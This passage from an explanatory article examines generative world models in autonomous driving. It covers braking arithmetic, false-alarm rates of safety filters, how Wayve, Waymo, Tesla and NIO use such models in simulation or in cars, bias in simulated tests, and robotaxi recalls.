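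Speed is another obstacle. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a simulator can be useful for evaluation but too slow for planning in the vehicle. Vista is an example.

Even a fast system needs time to stop. At a speed $v$, with a delay $t_d$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) takes 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop. A half-second delay in braking adds 7 metres.

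Suppose the waiting car pulls out when the ego vehicle is 25 metres away. The ego vehicle can stop within 23 metres if it starts to brake after half a second, but if one more wrong prediction delays braking by another half second, it hits the car at about 28 km/h. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and the delay leaves it too little time to stop.

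The fallback must be ready while there is still room to use it, so a filter that halts only when it becomes uncertain may act too late. A robot arm can usually stop within centimetres. At JEPA-Shield's top speed, the same braking would take about 19 centimetres.

The formula can also provide a rule that needs no world model. With a half-second delay, a vehicle that must be able to stop before a side street 10 metres ahead can drive at no more than 30 km/h, whether or not the generated street is empty. But a vehicle that applied this rule at every side street with a blocked view would slow down constantly.

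### How often cautious systems intervene

Critics of such filters can argue that a vehicle that keeps stopping is not useful and may cause accidents behind it, and some measured false-alarm rates support them. When Marques and colleagues calibrated separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths and adapted them to the scene, their monitors recognised 89.6% and 88.4% of the paths that led to a collision, but also raised false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. Without calibration, the monitors raised almost no false alarms but recognised only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe paths.

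At two decisions a second, a false alarm rate of 51.8% means about 3,700 false alarms an hour, too many for a vehicle to make an emergency stop at each one. If one path in 1,000 would lead to a collision, only about one alarm in 580 would be correct. The tests used difficult scenes, including sudden braking and pedestrians on the road, so the rate in ordinary traffic could differ.

UNISafe had a similar drawback when used with a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations. It reduced failures on the block task from 44% to 15%, but attempts that ran out of time rose from 4% to 28%. Successes increased only from 52% to 57%, so most of the avoided failures became timeouts.

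Other systems intervened with little loss of progress. In a closed-loop simulation, Chang and Ahmed replaced a planner's chosen path when its predicted clearance was negative and a better path was available. They did this in 6.8% of 5,409 decisions, and the average driving score fell from 0.944 to 0.940. However, the collision score did not change, and their guarantee did not apply because the simulation used a clearance limit of zero without the conformal correction. In JEPA-Shield's parking tests, the safety check increased the success rate because attempts that would have ended in a collision could continue.

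How much these safeguards disrupt driving depends partly on how the vehicle responds. Choosing another path or easing off the accelerator disturbs traffic less than an emergency stop, so a vehicle can do either more often. The disruption also depends on the predictor. In Chang and Ahmed's test at a 5% error rate, using the worst samples instead of one predicted future reduced the share of paths without a certificate from 59% to 16%, with the same formal guarantee.

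## What companies run in the vehicle and what they run in simulation

Wayve, Waymo and Tesla use their video-generating world models to train and test driving software in simulation. The Chinese carmaker NIO says that a world model drives its cars, but it uses that name for its whole driving system, and public accounts do not establish that a car generates several possible futures and compares them before acting.

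### Wayve: scenes made to order

Wayve published GAIA-2, the successor to GAIA-1, in March 2025. Russell, Hu and colleagues describe it in *GAIA-2* (2025) as a diffusion model with 8.4 billion parameters that generates up to five camera views at once. They trained it on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. The model created scenes without earlier footage in 70% of the training tasks and continued from earlier footage, as a planner would need it to, in only 20%.

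The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International illustrates the case for such a tool with US figures of one crash per 535,000 miles driven and a tree involved in 0.064% of crashes. At those rates, a company would have to drive about 840 million miles to record one collision with a tree.

Developers can place other road users in a GAIA-2 scene by specifying 3D boxes. During training, Wayve randomly withheld some boxes so that the model could work with incomplete instructions. This also taught the model that a street can contain vehicles without a box, so a developer who places three cars may get a fourth. Russell and colleagues measured how well the generated objects overlapped with the requested boxes, but they do not report how many road users the model invented or left out. They acknowledge that GAIA-2 occasionally produces inconsistent scenes, especially in long or complex videos,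 and call for better failure detection.

In GAIA-2, as in GAIA-1, an oncoming car swerved. The researchers had steered the ego vehicle towards oncoming traffic without specifying its speed, and it also slowed down. A policy that drifts into the wrong lane could pass a test in which other drivers always make room. Developers can prevent this by using boxes to keep the oncoming car on its course, but then they have to decide themselves how its driver behaves.

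GAIA-1 could not generate video in real time, and Russell and colleagues write that GAIA-2 still needs a lot of computation to do so. Its successor, GAIA-3, which Wayve launched on 2 December 2025 (MarkLines, *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*), is also for offline use. According to James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, the company claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. James doesn't give the rates, so the fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. It is also unclear from the claim how a reviewer would notice a test in which the half-hidden car never appeared.

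Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on a way to answer such questions in DriveSafeSim, a project with UK government funding. According to Zenzic, a British organisation for automated transport, one of the project's objectives is a framework for judging simulator fidelity.

### Waymo and Tesla: changing what happened

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and lidar (laser) scans. Waymo (2026) describes the model as part of its simulator, so the model's output can affect a robotaxi's decisions only through the software that Waymo trains or tests with it.

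In Waymo's examples, the software encounters an elephant, a tornado and a flooded street. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of general video, which lets Waymo simulate events that its own cars have never recorded. Waymo therefore has no real drive through a tornado to compare with the simulated one. The same model also generates the lidar, so the lidar can't serve as an independent check.

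Waymo also wants to use the model to find out whether its vehicle could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. When the Purdue researchers tested this kind of question in a simulator, direct predictions often failed to reproduce the other vehicle's manoeuvre. If the generated driver gives way when the real one would not have, a sensible decision to yield looks overcautious, and engineers may train the software to be more assertive.

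Waymo says long simulations are harder to keep stable, but that a more efficient version of the model can handle them. Its announcement gives no rate of invented or missing objects. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement also lacks benchmark results and independent evaluations.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's driving technology at a research workshop in Honolulu in October 2025, and a recording, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), went online on 24 October. According to the financial news site Longport, Tesla's "World Simulator" generates continuous video from several viewpoints, and Tesla can use it for closed-loop tests. TeslaMagz, a site about the company, reports that engineers can add a running pedestrian or replay a moment when Tesla's driver-assistance software made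 a mistake.

Both accounts describe offline use, but they are press reports and do not establish how Tesla checks the generated scenes. Tesla can at least compare a replay with the original recording, which shows the hazard that the software handled badly. If the replay omits that hazard, the retrained software can pass without having learned to handle it.

### What runs in a NIO car

NIO presented its world model, NWM, in July 2024 and started installing it in customers' cars in 2025. It released version 2.0 on 28 January 2026, initially for more than 460,000 cars, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). In June, NIO began sending version 2.5 to about 700,000 users.

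The name NWM is used for more than one thing. According to ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO's World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025), the foundation version, which can generate video of several possible futures, is used for training and does not run in the car. This is the outlet's description, not NIO's. In a 2026 press release carried by Philippines News Gazette, *NIO and HERE Technologies expand European collaboration to support fresher maps*, the mapping company HERE calls NWM "NIO's end to end AI driving architecture". NWM in this second sense can run in a car without generating video there.

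*Inside NIO's Smart Driving Turnaround* (ChinaEVHome, 2026) reports that version 2.5 outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands directly instead of first planning a path. NIO says this makes the car respond faster. It could also make safety checks harder, because they need a path to compare with the obstacles. Niu Meimei, a NIO product manager, responded to such doubts in May by saying that the commands together still produce a path, so the system can keep its "trajectory-based fallback safeguards". The article does not specify what triggers these safeguards or whether they use separate sensors. If they depend on the same perception network as the driving model, they could miss a half-hidden car that the model also misses.

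NIO announced version 3.0 of its world model, NWM, on 25 November 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *蔚来世界模型 NWM 3.0 发布* that the new version combines two kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, a world model renders future frames of about 8.3 million pixels each. In the other, it predicts a compact description of the future scene without rendering a complete image, which NIO claims is about 100 times faster per step.

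Reinforcement learning in a world model normally happens before release, which suggests offline use. Lebanon24's *ثورة في عالم السيارات.. نيو تكشف عن تقنيات ذكاء اصطناعي جديدة* (2026) says version 3.0 uses the car's computing power to anticipate traffic and plan more efficiently. This could describe either a network that predicts latent futures on the road or one that learned to anticipate traffic during training. NIO helped develop PlanWAM, the research planner that uses a predicted latent future, but neither account says NWM works the same way. Lebanon24 adds that the performance figures come from NIO's own tests and that the system assists a driver rather than replacing one.

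NIO's safety figures do not show how accurate its predictions are. In October, its chief executive, William Li, said that cars with the system had covered 9.14 billion kilometres in 112 million hours (IT之家, *李斌*, 2026). According to NIO's internal data, drivers using the system travel eight times as far safely as people driving alone. But the totals imply an average speed of 82 km/h, so much of this distance was probably on motorways, where there are fewer accidents per kilometre than in towns. The figures also include all the cases where an attentive driver corrected the system.

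Another Chinese company, Momenta, announced the "mass production debut" of its R7 reinforcement learning world model in 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026). As with NIO, it is unclear from this phrase whether the car generates predicted futures itself or only runs software trained on them.

### Why errors in simulation still matter

A faulty policy can pass a simulated test if the simulator shows success where the real attempt fails. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an example from robotics. A real robot arm missed a piece of fruit, but when researchers gave a world model the same starting scene and movements, it generated a video of the gripper lifting the fruit. On the same benchmark, called WorldOracle, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object the arm handled. O'Shei attributes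 the false successes to training data in which most attempts succeed. Driving recordings are similarly biased towards safe outcomes.

Running more simulations does not remove this bias. Suppose the half-hidden car pulls out in 20% of real encounters, and a policy that never slows down hits it every time. If the world model shows the car pulling out in only 2% of its videos, the simulated collision rate will be about 2%. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 0.03 after a million, so the developers become more certain of a figure that is ten times too low. They would still notice a 2% collision rate, but the same bias could hide a rarer fault.

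Developers have time to check a simulated scene, whereas nobody can review a live prediction before the vehicle acts on it. They can watch the scene again, compare it with recordings, repeat the test in another simulator and release the software to a few cars before the rest, but these checks are optional. According to ChinaEVHome, NIO's own software tools have shortened model development cycles from one or two weeks to one or two days. Shorter cycles help engineers correct faults sooner but could also leave less time to find them.

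A fault that survives these checks reaches many cars at once. If 700,000 cars each pass ten side streets with a blocked view every day, and the policy fails once in a million such encounters, the fleet would average seven failures a day. Both rates are invented. A random error in a live prediction affects one car on one occasion, but a systematic one would also affect the whole fleet.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging these simulators. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), the founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, reports a realism score of 99.7%. This is the company's own claim, and a high overall score can hide errors concentrated in a few dangerous scenes. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to evaluate a world model for safety-critical deployment.

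### Where engineers want the prediction to happen

The case for generating futures in the vehicle is that no training set contains the exact street ahead. A policy trained offline relies on patterns learned from other situations, while a planner with a world model can predict where each manoeuvre might lead in the current one. If those predictions are images, engineers can inspect them later. XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, comes close to this position with X-Mind, a predictive world model with "visual chain of thought", in which it reasons through intermediate images. But AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils X-Mind predictive world model for autonomous driving* (2026) describes X-Mind as part of a road map for future systems, not as a feature that already controls customers' cars.

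Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a generative world model that runs in real time, although it is for closed-loop simulation. Real-time speed is enough for a simulator, but a planner that compares three futures of three seconds each within half a second needs nine seconds of video in that time, or 18 times real-time speed.

Supporters of latent prediction want to avoid generating images at all. Yang and colleagues argue that learning to reconstruct a scene mixes perception with planning and makes the plans worse, so they shaped WorldRFT's latent states around the planning task. If NIO's claim of a hundredfold speed gain holds, latent prediction would also leave time for more samples or a separate safety check. However, as with PlanWAM, engineers cannot check the predictions by eye.

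Lou Tiancheng, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, sees the world model mainly as a way to train the car's software. In an article for KrASIA, he argues that realistic images matter less than whether other road users respond correctly to the vehicle. If they don't, he says, the software learns to drive in an "incomplete fiction". Comma.ai's driving policy, by Goff and colleagues, was trained in a world model and drives without it.

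Above all, Lou demands that developers be able to diagnose failures. Suppose a car fails to stop for the vehicle from the side street. If the car never detected the headlight, engineers should improve perception. If it detected the vehicle but didn't plan to slow down, they should change the policy, and if it planned to slow down but braked too late, they should adjust the controls. But if it predicted that the other driver would wait, the fault may lie in the world model used to train it. If developers can't tell these failures apart, Lou warns, more simulation "may only amplify hidden errors".

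He also points out that recordings of human drivers show how people react to other people, not to a car that drives differently. Companies therefore need to observe how people react to their cars on the road and use that to correct the model. This is a strong argument against treating a simulator as finished, but it also means companies will find some errors only after the software is in traffic.

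### Recalls, and why blame is hard to assign

No company or investigator appears to have publicly attributed a road incident to a hallucinated prediction from a generative world model. This is weak evidence that no such incident has happened, because a collision looks much the same from the outside regardless of its cause.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some could enter closed roadworks on fast roads and continue at high speed. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, by the Chinese technology column 具身研习社 (2026), explains that a car might do this because it failed to recognise the closure or because it gave priority to avoiding another risk. The article cautions against treating the recall as simply a defect in Waymo's world model. In May, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 vehicles because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road, three months after it showed a simulated flood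 in an announcement. Waymo has not said whether it used such scenes to test the recalled software, so the recall does not prove that the simulation was wrong.

The column also mentions that Zoox, a competitor, recalled 270 robotaxis in 2025 because its system misjudged the paths of other vehicles. The column does not link this prediction error to a generative model, and conventional prediction software makes such errors too.

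To attribute a collision to a prediction made in the car, an investigator would need the sensor data, the futures generated for each manoeuvre and the planner's scores for them. They would also need the random noise used for each future, because rerunning the model with different noise could generate a different street. If the policy had learned the behaviour in simulation, the car would contain no false video. The investigator would have to find the scenes responsible in the company's training data, then retrain the policy without them to see whether it still failed to slow down.
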